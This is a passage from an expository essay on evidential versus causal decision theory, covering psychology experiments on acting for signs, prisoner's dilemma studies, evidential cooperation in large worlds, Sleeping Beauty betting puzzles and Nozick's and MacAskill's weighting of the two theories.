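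A different reader raised the opposite problem, a supposed benefit without the feeling. On a blog, Barta had used the hitchhiker as a model for intellectual property. People presumably create works partly because they expect others to pay, just as the driver rescues people who will pay. The reader objected that two generations have grown up seeing almost nothing wrong with copying music and films. This is weak evidence against the filter, because file-sharing is far too recent for natural selection to have shaped our feelings about it.

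The hypothesis is most plausible for promises and for trust between people who can read each other, because in those cases the benefit depended on what someone would later do. But Perplexed, the reader who explained the hitchhiker's payment by a sense of honour, thought that selection gave us a roughly standard decision theory and then adjusted our values. Both accounts predict that honest people would have prospered, so to test whether people respond to acausal links themselves, we need cases where the link varies and the values stay the same.

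### Ice water and a healthy heart

The best-known experiment on acting for the sake of a sign is by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. They tested 38 undergraduates at Stanford, under the pretence of studying how rapid changes in temperature affect the heart after exercise:

1. Each student held a forearm in circulating ice water until the discomfort became too much.
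2. The experimenters then explained that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer and healthier life. They told some students that people with the better heart can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Charts of life expectancy backed up the story.
3. The students pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

Holding out longer, or giving up sooner, could not change anyone's heart. Even so, most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had just learned was a good sign. Exercise alone cannot explain the result, because the experimenters reversed which direction was the good sign for some students.

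According to the Stanford University News Service, most of the students denied consciously trying to change their tolerance. The popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind puts the number at 29 of 38, and reports that 60% of them believed they had a healthy heart. Among the nine who admitted trying, only 20% believed it, according to a similar site, Dinámicas Grupales. These groups are small, and 20% of nine is about two people.

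The students behaved a little like evidentialists, but EDT does not support what they did. Suppose that half of all people have the better heart, and that exercise naturally raises tolerance in 80% of them and in 20% of everyone else. Someone whose tolerance rises then has an 80% chance of having the better heart. Now suppose that three quarters of people who have heard the story hold out for longer whatever their heart is like. Tolerance will rise in 95% of people with the better heart and in 80% of the others, so someone whose tolerance rises has only about a 54% chance of having the better heart. A student who knows that she held out just to get the good sign learns nothing about her heart, so her probability stays at 50% and the extra pain is a waste by her own EEV.

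The tickle defence explains this, because the correlation disappears once a student accounts for her motive. The sign could reassure only the students who did not notice what they were doing, which fits the difference between those who denied trying and those who admitted it.

There are two views of how someone can try to do something without noticing. The philosopher Alfred Mele, quoted in *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), sees the students' behavior as ordinary wishful thinking. Their wish for a healthy heart leads them to shift their tolerance and also to believe that they are not doing so on purpose, and no part of the mind sets out to deceive another. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that wishful thinking usually biases how people interpret evidence, whereas these students produced the evidence themselves. To shift their tolerance, something in the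 students has to register how long they would naturally have lasted.

"Self-Deception as Self-Signalling" proposes that one mental mechanism chooses a person's acts and another interprets them. Her *deep belief*, which she cannot inspect, drives what she does and says, and her *experienced belief* determines how she then feels. As in Prelec and Bodner's model, she chooses an act partly for what it seems to reveal about her. If she realises this, the act reassures her much less, though she may still feel compelled to perform it.

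Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ran an experiment in which people repeatedly judged their own performance in a competitive sorting task. The judgements could not improve anyone's performance, but they could raise a person's hopes of winning. The amount of self-deception varied with the financial incentives, and confidence was highest in people who deceived themselves moderately. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which people tracked a moving dot, to test the hypothesis that people can mistake a deliberate act for a mere symptom only if the situation is imprecise enough. A test with ice water is quite imprecise, since it is hard to say exactly when you can no longer bear the cold.

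Shoppers also seem to be affected by what their choices reveal about their character. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a study in which Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch offered people virtuous goods, such as apples, and tempting ones, such as cookies. People would pay relatively more for a virtuous good when the alternatives included a tempting one, because choosing it showed self-control only if there was a temptation to resist. They would pay relatively more for a tempting good when all the alternatives were tempting too, because choosing it then revealed no weakness.

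These results are good evidence that people care what their acts reveal, but weaker evidence that they give weight to acausal benefits, because the acts also have causal benefits. A student who holds out in the ice water feels a moment of relief, and a shopper who picks the apples gets to feel disciplined.

### Votes and partners

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment was about voting, where reassurance about health plays no part. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which kind of voter decides an election. In the first, the result depended on people who thought like the student, so her own vote could be a sign that others on her side were voting too. In the second, her vote was no sign of the result. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote after reading the first.

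This case resembles the psychological twin case more than the ice water case does. Even if a voter notices why she is voting, her choice may still be evidence about like-minded people, because they may be going through the same reasoning. But the students only stated an intention, and some may have thought their voting could induce others to vote. Any who believed that were counting an imaginary causal benefit.

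The prisoner's dilemma allows a sharper test. Once a selfish player knows what the other player has done, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so both CDT and EDT tell her to defect. If she doesn't know, CDT still tells her to defect, but EDT tells her to cooperate if she thinks the two choices are closely enough correlated. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many subjects defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

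*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) collected the defection rates from that work and from four later studies, by Croson, by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg. The most recent replication is by Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*. They recruited 91 students and excluded 19, mostly for answering too fast or too uniformly to be credible. The remaining 72 each played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition. They thought they were playing against anonymous strangers, but the opponents did not exist.

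| Study | Defect if partner defected | Defect if partner cooperated | Defect if move unknown | Shortfall when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% | 2 points |
| Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% | 5 points |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 18 points |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| Xin and colleagues | 80.1% | 69.9% | 64.1% | 5.8 points |

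The last column shows how far the defection rate under uncertainty falls below the lower of the two rates when the partner's move is known. If players did what they would have done on learning the partner's move, the rate under uncertainty would lie between the other two, but in every study it lies below both. Concern for the partner does not easily explain this, because you would expect people to be kindest to a partner they know has cooperated. But the gap varies widely, and in four of the six studies it is under six percentage points.

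Moreira and Wichert regard the pattern as a violation of classical probability and model it with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory. Evidential reasoning can explain it without that mathematics. Once an evidentialist is told what her partner did, her own choice no longer gives her evidence about it, so she loses her reason to cooperate.

Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who asked what she would do if her partner cooperated, and then if he defected, would find that she preferred to defect in both cases. Shafir and Tversky interpreted Newcomb's problem in the same way. On this account, people take one box because they haven't considered separately what they would prefer if the million were there and if it weren't, not because they are weighing the million that goes with their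 choice.

Xin and colleagues considered a third explanation, people's readiness to be kind. They used each player's choices and response times to fit a model in which a decision starts nearer to one option and then drifts until it reaches a threshold. The starting point represents an intuitive leaning towards cooperating or defecting, and the speed of the drift represents a considered preference. Changes in the starting point accounted for about a third of the explained variation in how much people's defection changed between conditions, and changes in the drift accounted for most of the rest.

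On average, though, players leaned towards cooperation just as much when they knew the partner had cooperated as when they knew nothing about the partner's choice. The difference between these two conditions is the crucial one for evidentialists, and players who showed it tended to have a weaker considered preference for defecting. This is equally consistent with evidential reasoning and with a failure to think the problem through.

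### When people know what causes what

Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010), in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, came closest to testing whether people weigh causal and acausal gains equally, because they kept the probabilities the same and changed only the causal story. They gave six imaginary business decisions to 116 undergraduates, five of whom they later excluded. In one, you work for the Bank of Japan and must buy either dollars or euros while a competitor faces the same choice.

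| Your choice | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| Buy dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Buy euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Buying euros pays more in each column. But in every scenario, your competitor's past choices had matched yours 90% of the time. At that rate, buying dollars has an EEV of $905 million and buying euros has one of $210 million. In some scenarios, the competitor would decide after hearing your announcement, so your choice could cause his. In others, each of you had decided independently based on economic data. Others included no causal explanation.

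People chose the cooperative option 49% of the time when their choice could influence the competitor, 36% when both choices had a common cause, and 34% when they were given no causal explanation. The first figure differs significantly from the other two. If people gave acausal benefits equal weight and believed the 90% figure, they would cooperate equally often in all three conditions, so causal influence matters to them.

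The students' written explanations suggest that some of the remaining cooperation rested on a causal mistake. In the two scenarios without a causal story, only 12% and 4% of the students who wrote as though they could influence the competitor took the dominant option, compared with 94% and 82% of those who wrote as though some outside factor affected both parties. Many of the cooperators in these scenarios therefore seem to have acted for a causal benefit they had imagined. But the students wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have invented an influence to justify their choice.

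The experiment doesn't show that people reject acausal benefits either. A student who knows that both choices depend on economic data might reason that, once she has seen the data, her own choice is no further evidence about her competitor's. She would then buy euros even if she followed EDT, for the same reason that Coco eats his chocolate. To separate the theories cleanly, the experiment would have needed a correlation that remains after the student accounts for everything she knows, as it does with a psychological twin.

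The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger have studied how much ordinary people treat others as their twins. Krueger (2008) explains that in *social projection*, most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but have much vaguer expectations of outsiders. Surveys of American voters show that this projection can be strong but has limits. In 1980, 87% of Jimmy Carter's supporters and 80% of Ronald Reagan's supporters expected their own candidate to win the presidency. In 1984, only 29% of Walter Mondale's supporters expected him to beat Reagan.

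A selfish player who projects her own attitudes onto a stranger could cooperate with him as she would with a psychological twin. *Perceptions of Self and Other* reports that players who project are more likely to cooperate, and that concern for reputation or self-image does not explain this. Acevedo and Krueger (2005), in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people reason this way about human partners but not about non-human ones. That makes sense if people expect a partner to choose as they do because the partner is similar to them.

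However, the link between projection and cooperation can run in either direction. You may cooperate because you expect your partner to match you, or you may decide to cooperate for some other reason and then assume that your partner has done the same. The expected match motivates you only in the first case. The difference between human and non-human partners does not show which explanation is right, because people may also care more about other people than about machines.

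### What philosophers choose

Philosophers have thought about the question more than the Stanford undergraduates in the ice-water experiment, and they also disagree. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and about 31% taking one. Many of the others took neither side.

Other groups are more likely to favor taking one box. One hypothesis in the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* is that LessWrong readers allow for the chance that they have the wrong decision theory, and give up $1,000 because a million may depend on it. Someone who takes one box for that reason might still think that CDT is probably correct. So, as with the letters to Gardner, we can't infer from the number of one-boxers how many people give acausal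 benefits equal weight.

A survey answer is also a cheap way to take one box. Nobody who ticked that option had to leave $1,000 behind.

### From motives to reasons

Beyond his claim about motives, Drescher thinks that selection favoured minds that act on acausal links because acting on them is *correct*. But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and drivers who rescue only people they expect to pay will also rescue someone who would pay out of superstition. A causalist can accept this whole history of selection, since each driver's judgement causes a rescue and each rescue causes more descendants. She will add, as Parfit did against Gauthier, that a useful disposition can still lead to irrational acts.

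The number of people who act on acausal benefits is also a poor guide to how anyone should choose. The students who held out for longer in the ice water went against both CDT and EDT, if they knew what they were doing. In the business scenarios where the competitor would wait and respond, both theories favoured cooperating, yet 51% of the choices were not to cooperate, so many people can misjudge even an ordinary causal benefit.

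Causalists might argue that evolution explains away the attraction of taking one box, but the same suspicion applies to the attraction of taking both. If we feel drawn to one box only because trustworthy people once had more children, we would feel that way whether or not the million is a reason to leave the $1,000. Likewise, our ancestors seldom met anyone who could predict them as well as Newcomb's predictor, so those who ignored everything they could not influence would usually have done well, and dominance would have seemed just as obvious to them even if it were wrong in Newcomb's problem.

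## Adding up acausal benefits across many similar agents

In Newcomb's problem and the twin case, the acausal benefit comes from one predictor or one partner. If many people reason as you do, your choice is evidence about what they will all choose, and small benefits can add up to a large one. Someone who gives acausal benefits the same weight as causal ones may have reason to make sacrifices for people she will never meet.

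### From one partner to many

In Drescher's 2009 talk, two players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is therefore $1 better whatever the other player does. Let *q* be the chance that the other player matches you, whichever act you choose. Then

$$\mathrm{EEV}(\text{cooperate})=99q$$

$$\mathrm{EEV}(\text{defect})=q+100(1-q)=100-99q.$$

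An evidentialist cooperates if *q* is above 100/198, or about 50.5%. Her partner only has to match her choice slightly more often than chance, so one of Leslie's crude replicas would be enough.

But two players can match often even when neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. If 95% of people defect, each independently of the others, two strangers match about 90% of the time. The acausal benefit of cooperating depends on the *shift*, which is the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, minus the probability that she cooperates given that you defect. The shift is zero for these strangers. When *q* is the same for both acts, the shift is 2*q* − 1, and cooperating has the higher EEV if the shift is more than 1/99, or about one percentage point.

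The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose that helping costs you *c* and that you gain *b* whenever another agent helps. Let *n* be the number of other agents whose choices are correlated with yours, and *s* the shift for each of them. Helping has the higher EEV if

$$n\,b\,s>c.$$

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) illustrates this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives you $5. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. By the formula, you should answer C if the shift is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, the threshold falls to 2.5 in a million.

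If you give acausal benefits a weight of *w*, the left side of the formula becomes *wnbs*. With 20 players and a shift of 20 percentage points, you should answer C only if *w* is above 0.66. With a million other players and the same shift, a weight of 0.00002 is enough. Helping in a very large group is therefore weak evidence that someone weighs acausal and causal benefits equally. The same is true of taking one box when the visible prize is only $1,000.

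### Estimating the shift

Drescher argued that two perfectly rational players who recognise each other as rational should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same answer. He hoped that a weaker link of the same kind would justify cooperation between ordinary people, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of that case and left the question open.

Part of the difficulty is that we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. Suppose you have no idea what share of people cooperate, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, and you regard yourself as a typical person. Your choice is then like one answer in an opinion poll. The probability that the next person cooperates is 2/3 given that you do and 1/3 given that you don't, a difference of 1/3. If you have already seen *m* other people choose, the difference falls to 1/(*m*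 + 3). After 100 people it is 1/103, which is too small to justify cooperating in Drescher's dilemma. Oesterheld likewise thinks that correlated choices have few implications for how people on Earth should treat one another.

You also know more about yourself than which act you chose, including your reasons for choosing it. If you cooperate because of an argument about correlated agents, your choice is evidence mainly about people who know that argument. This may make the shift in the probability of cooperating larger for each of them, but it reduces *n*, the number of agents your choice is evidence about.

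Another problem is that the correlation can depend on what the players believe about it. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are linked *self-confirming* if it comes true when both agents hold it. Suppose two similar players face a prisoner's dilemma. The belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming, because players who hold it both cooperate. The belief that they decide independently is also self-confirming, because players who hold it defect whatever they expect of each other. The belief that they will choose differently is not, because each player then expects to profit by defecting, so both defect. Two imperfectly similar players could therefore settle on either of the first two beliefs, and neither would find evidence of a mistake.

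The shift can be investigated to some extent. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that evidentialists will use resources to find out whether their correlations are high enough to make a deal worthwhile, provided that the evidence takes few resources to get and could change their minds. But they would need to know what to look for. Records of past choices show how often people make the same choice, which they can do without being correlated.

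### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld looks for correlated agents about whom we have almost no other evidence. Many physicists think the universe extends far beyond what we could observe or reach. If it is large enough, it probably contains many agents who think about problems like these much as we do. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL, is the proposal that we should help fulfil these agents' values, because doing so is evidence that they help fulfil ours.

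In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little suffering left where you live. You can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 by your values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value these things. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also has a lot of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as you do, your building the happy society is evidence that she relieves the suffering.

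The agent you help need not be the one who helps you. Oesterheld thinks you should even help agents who could never do anything for your values, because your choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can. But the agents you help must care about what happens in your part of the universe, and you need some idea of what they want.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out when everyone gains. He sorts agents into *types* according to their values and circumstances. Let *p*(*t*′ | *t*) be the probability, for an agent of type *t*, that any other given agent is of type *t*′. Let *G*<sub>t′</sub> be what type *t* gains when an agent of type *t*′ follows the compromise instead of pursuing only its own values, and let *L* be what type *t* loses when one of its own members does so. With a large number of agents, the compromise benefits type *t*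 if

$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\,G_{t'}>p(t\mid t)\,L.$$

The right-hand side is needed because your choice is also evidence about what agents who share your values will do. If you compromise, they probably do too, and your values lose whatever those agents would otherwise have achieved for them. Treutlein leaves out your own sacrifice because it is negligible by comparison.

With enough correlated agents, nearly all the gains and losses from a compromise are acausal, so *w*, the weight given to acausal benefits, multiplies both sides and cancels. Someone who gives acausal benefits a tenth of their full weight should therefore accept the same compromises as an evidentialist. A causalist puts all her resources into her own values, because her weight is zero.

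In one of Treutlein's worked examples there are two types, and each agent divides its resources between its own values and the other type's. Returns diminish, so that four times the resources produce only twice the value. Let *p* be the probability that another agent shares your values, and suppose that everyone spends a share *a* on their own. The expected value to you, per agent, is

$$p\sqrt{a}+(1-p)\sqrt{1-a}.$$

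Without a compromise, *a* is 1 and the value is *p*. The best compromise sets *a* at *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which increases the value by a proportion of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-2p(1-p)}}{p}-1.$$

The last column of the table shows the gains when value instead grows with the logarithm of resources and each agent has a billion units.

| Chance that another agent shares your values | Share you give away (square-root returns) | Gain (square-root returns) | Gain (logarithmic returns) |
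|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains from compromise almost vanish once most agents share your values. Armstrong found the same pattern earlier and called it a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, the first resources devoted to a neglected value do so much good that compromise remains worthwhile even when a larger share of agents have your values.

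Treutlein points out that doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to you enter the model in the same way as doubts about whether they exist. Suppose agents who share your values and agents who don't are equally common, but the shift is three times as large for those who do. With square-root returns, you should give away only 10% of your resources, as in the middle row. If the shift is nine times as large, you should give away about 1%.

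DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, and sketches a model of decision-making on which this is plausible. Oesterheld argues that agents with different goals can still make the decision to cooperate in the same way. Each player in Hofstadter's game wants money in a different bank account, yet they can still reason alike. But those players face identical choices, whereas you and the art lover face the same choice only if you both describe it as "help other values or pursue your own". An agent who never thinks of her situation in those terms may not be correlated with you at all.

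Correlated agents also have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that, to avoid waste, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. He suggests they could converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, which in simple cases maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. But a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and making its own compromise. If an agent settles on terms that few others would choose, its choice is evidence about only those few.

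### Counting the same agents twice

Adding up benefits across similar agents can go wrong even when the correlation is perfect. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart.

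Armstrong adds a bet. Each time she wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares about her total winnings and always makes the same choice. If she considers a price of *x* pounds on Sunday, her expected profit from a policy of buying is

$$\tfrac12\times 2(1-x)-\tfrac12\,x=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so she should plan to pay up to two thirds of a pound, or about 67p.

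When she wakes, many philosophers think that her probability for tails should be 2/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, two thirds of the awakenings would follow tails. If she is also an evidentialist, she treats buying now as a sign that she buys at the other awakening too, so she credits her choice with two profits after tails. Her expected profit is now

$$\tfrac23\times 2(1-x)-\tfrac13\,x=\tfrac43-\tfrac53x,$$

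and she will pay up to 80p. At a price of 75p she buys, although on Sunday she would expect to lose 12.5p on average by doing so. She has counted the extra awakening once in the probability of tails and again in the size of the prize.

| Her probability for tails | She counts only this purchase | She counts both purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50p | 67p |
| 2/3 | 67p | 80p |

The table gives the most she will pay, and only two of the combinations match her Sunday plan. As Armstrong notes, an evidentialist who keeps the probability at 1/2 generally acts like a causalist who raises it to 2/3. If she starts from 2/3, the case counts against equal weight, because giving acausal benefits any weight makes her pay too much. The case supports equal weight if she starts from 1/2, because she then pays too little unless she gives them full weight.

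In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that the mistake can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening she may take another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she counts the second bet's winnings twice after tails and gives tails a probability of 2/3, she values the bet at about $1.67 and accepts it. She then loses $2 overall whichever way the coin lands.

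The problem also arises without memory loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a case by Paul Christiano, in which you may bet on a mathematical statement that you initially think is 50% likely to be true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time tells you that it is true, so you become 99% confident. Suppose that 10,000 copies of you, spread across a large universe, face the same bet with their own calculators, and that you care equally about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 9,900 of you see "true", and if it is false, only 100 do. You therefore think that your choice settles 9,900 bets if the statement is true and 100 if it is false. By that calculation you should risk up to $9,801 to win $1, although 99% confidence alone justifies risking only $99.

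One remedy is to skip the update, as in updateless decision theory. The number of copies who share your observation then affects your choice in the way that updating would have. In Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, Beauty uses the coin's original probabilities, takes into account that her decisions are linked, and pays up to 67p, without having to decide how probable tails is when she wakes.

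However, keeping the probability at 1/2 may not protect every evidentialist. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant in which evidentialists accept a losing set of bets whether their probability for heads in the original problem would be 1/2 or 1/3. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, this happens because agents can make identical decisions without having identical evidence. Leaving out the update corrects the count only for agents who have observed the same thing as you.

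The same essay defends evidentialists who do update. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet and avoid the loss. If she can't, she should do what looks best when she wakes, and by then she has good reason to think that tails is likely and that her choice is correlated with another one. The essay adds that it would be strange to change her beliefs about a coin to suit her decision theory or how much she cares about other people.

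This is a good reason not to choose probabilities just to make EDT work. But a Beauty who can't bind herself in advance still pays up to 80p for a coupon she would have valued at 67p on Sunday. If she is right to think that tails has a probability of 2/3, the natural conclusion is that she shouldn't also give full weight to the other purchase. She can avoid this by choosing a policy from Sunday's point of view, but then she is no longer applying EDT to single acts.

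### Agents who do or want the opposite

The formula for many agents assumes that those correlated with you tend to do what you do, and that you welcome the results. But some agents might be less likely to help given that you help. Others might make the same choice as you but have opposite values, so that you dislike the results. Suppose you take one box in Newcomb's problem and give the million to your favourite charity. A twin with opposite values also takes one box, and gives her million to a cause you oppose.

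If *n*<sub>+</sub> twins share your values, *n*<sub>−</sub> have opposite ones, and the shift is the same for all of them, the total benefit is

$$(n_+-n_-)\,b\,s.$$

If 600 twins are on your side and 400 are against you, the effect is the same as having only 200 on your side. If you have no idea which group is larger, the majority is as likely to be against you as for you. The expected difference is then zero, even though an exact tie is very unlikely, and the twins add nothing to the case for taking one box. The same problem threatens the Evidentialist's Wager, an argument that relies on large numbers of correlated agents to raise the stakes.

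There are some reasons to expect more friendly twins than hostile ones. Methods of reasoning that work well are likely to be common, whereas few agents would reason as you do and then reverse the conclusion. You are yourself an example of an agent who reasons as you do and wants what you want, but you know of no particular agent who reasons as you do and wants the opposite. And evolved creatures probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering, even if they disagree about much else. Even a small surplus can be enough, because if 51% of a billion twins are on your side and 49% are against you, the difference is 20 million.

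Looking for evidence about the surplus can change the correlation between your choices and your twins' choices. Suppose you and all your twins investigate, and you learn that your side is in the majority. The twins with opposite values learn that they are in the minority, so they no longer face the same decision as you, and your later choices are weaker evidence of theirs.

An evidentialist should also expect some cancellation. Treutlein mentions Oesterheld's example of people who campaign for their own moral views. If you campaign for your views, that is evidence that agents elsewhere campaign for theirs, and the efforts may neutralise each other. Because this reduces the benefit of campaigning, an evidentialist would put less effort into it and more into things that are good according to many value systems.

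### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many correlated agents. An evidentialist who cares about what happens everywhere may then find that the total value is infinite whether she helps or not. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so she can't say how much better helping is.

Twins with opposite values make this worse. Suppose there are infinitely many friendly twins, who share your values, and infinitely many hostile ones, who have the opposite values. Each friendly twin adds 1 to the total and each hostile one subtracts 1. If you count one friendly twin for every hostile one, the total keeps returning to zero. If you count two friendly twins for every hostile one, it grows without limit, even though you are counting the same twins. So you can't say there is a surplus of friendly twins until you choose an order in which to count.

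Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, but admits that if the universe is large enough for ECL, it is most likely infinite. He thinks a good theory of infinite ethics would plausibly leave his conclusions intact. He is more worried that there may be a continuous range of agents and values, which could raise new problems.

His condition for gains from trade suggests a way out, but one that a causalist has good reason to reject. The condition depends only on the proportions of different types of agents, not on their number, so you could measure those proportions in larger and larger regions around you and compare the average benefit per agent. However, one person's act makes no difference to an average over infinitely many agents. By this measure, causal benefits count for nothing unless correlated agents produce them too, and a causalist would conclude that nothing she does matters.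 An evidentialist therefore can't treat the measure as neutral between the two views.

Armstrong observes that his theory still works with infinitely many observers if their utilities are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad things can be for them. The totals then stay finite. But an agent who thinks the universe already contains an infinite amount of what she values may be so close to her limit that further cooperation is worth almost nothing to her.

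An evidentialist doesn't always need a total. If infinitely many pairs of twins play Drescher's dilemma, she can prefer cooperation because every player gets $99 if they all cooperate and $1 if they all defect. ECL is harder because the compromise makes some places worse by her values and others better. To say that she gains overall, she has to weigh infinitely many losses against infinitely many gains.

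## Giving acausal benefits partial weight under uncertainty

An evidentialist counts in full what a million correlated agents do, and a causalist ignores it. Someone who cannot tell which of them is right might give acausal benefits a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Her reason might be that she thinks these benefits count for something, but less than causal ones, or that she thinks they count either in full or not at all and is unsure which.

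### Partial force and partial belief

Nozick took the first view in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures that became the opening chapters of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He varied the sum in Newcomb's transparent box, and thought that few people would take both boxes for an extra $1 or take only the opaque box if that meant leaving $900,000 behind. If so, hardly anyone is willing to follow the argument for either choice regardless of the sum.

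Nozick proposed that you choose the act with the highest *decision-value*:

$$\mathrm{DV}(A)=W_c\,\mathrm{CEV}(A)+W_e\,\mathrm{EEV}(A).$$

If the two weights add up to 1, *W*<sub>e</sub> is the same as *w*. If the predictor is 99% accurate and you set *W*<sub>e</sub> at 0.1, you leave the visible prize behind when it is $1,000, but take both boxes once it exceeds $98,000. An evidentialist takes both only above $980,000, and a causalist takes both even if the visible prize is one cent.

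Nozick thought that CEV and EEV each capture legitimate reasons, so the weights do not measure doubt, and you should combine the two theories even if you have no doubts left. He gave no rule for setting the weights, but he thought they should fit the world you live in. To show why, he imagined pills that turn people into consistent followers of one theory. A causalist who will face many Newcomb problems with large prizes should take the evidentialist's pill, because it will cause her to win more. An evidentialist who will face many cases like Coco's chocolate should take the causalist's pill.

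In this formula, equal weights make an acausal dollar worth half a causal one, because EEV already includes an act's effects and adding CEV counts them twice. Nozick noticed the overlap and suggested limiting the evidential term to what does not derive from causal influence, which is roughly the acausal part. With that change, equal weights rank acts the same way EDT does.

The formula also makes cooperation depend on the payoffs. In one of Nozick's prisoner's dilemmas, each player gets 1,000 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1,001 and the other player gets nothing. Against a perfect twin, you should cooperate if *w* is above 0.001. In another, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 500 and a lone cooperator loses 200. If each gets 2 when both defect, the threshold for *w* is at least 0.995. Nozick accepted that you might rationally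 defect there even if you were certain that your partner would make the same choice.

Nozick also added a third term, *symbolic utility*, with its own weight. An act can take on some of the value of what it stands for. For example, someone may wash his hands compulsively because washing stands for being free of guilt, even though it need not remove any guilt or be evidence of innocence. Nozick kept this term separate because it does not follow the rules of expected value. A 50% chance of reaching a goal need not have half the goal's symbolic value, and what cooperating stands for depends on the whole table of payoffs.

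The other view, on which *w* measures doubt, comes from MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*. If *c* is your credence in EDT, meaning your degree of confidence that it is correct, and the rest of your credence is in CDT, you choose the act with the highest

$$c\,\mathrm{EEV}(A)+(1-c)\,\mathrm{CEV}(A).$$

The arithmetic is the same as Nozick's with *w* equal to *c*, but the meaning is different. If you are 10% confident in EDT, you think there is a 10% chance that a life saved acausally counts in full, not that it is worth a tenth of a life. A decisive argument for CDT would reduce *c* to zero but could leave Nozick's weights unchanged.

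MacAskill uses this to make sense of verdicts that seem to conflict. Someone who is 5% confident in EDT takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem, where a credence of 0.1% is enough. With the figures used earlier for Coco, she eats the chocolate, because abstaining requires a credence above 8%. Paul has a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose that success is worth 2 to him, dying is worth −100, and his chance of being a psychopath is 1%, or 90% given that he presses. He should then refuse to press if his credence in EDT is above about 1%, so a credence of 5% gives the popular answer about both Coco and Paul.

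But the answers depend on the stakes. If the migraine were ten times as bad, the same person would give up chocolate, even though abstaining still wouldn't help prevent the migraine.

MacAskill thinks that taking this uncertainty into account strengthens the case for CDT. It could, because if a credence of 0.1% in EDT is enough to justify taking one box, then feeling inclined to do so is no reason to be much more confident in EDT than that.

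### Evidence for hedging

*Hedging* means letting the stakes under each theory, as well as your confidence in it, settle what you do. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, defend it with two cases in which a predictor hands out medicine:

1. The opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box holds a stick of gum.
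2. The opaque box holds a million doses and a stick of gum if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box holds another million doses.

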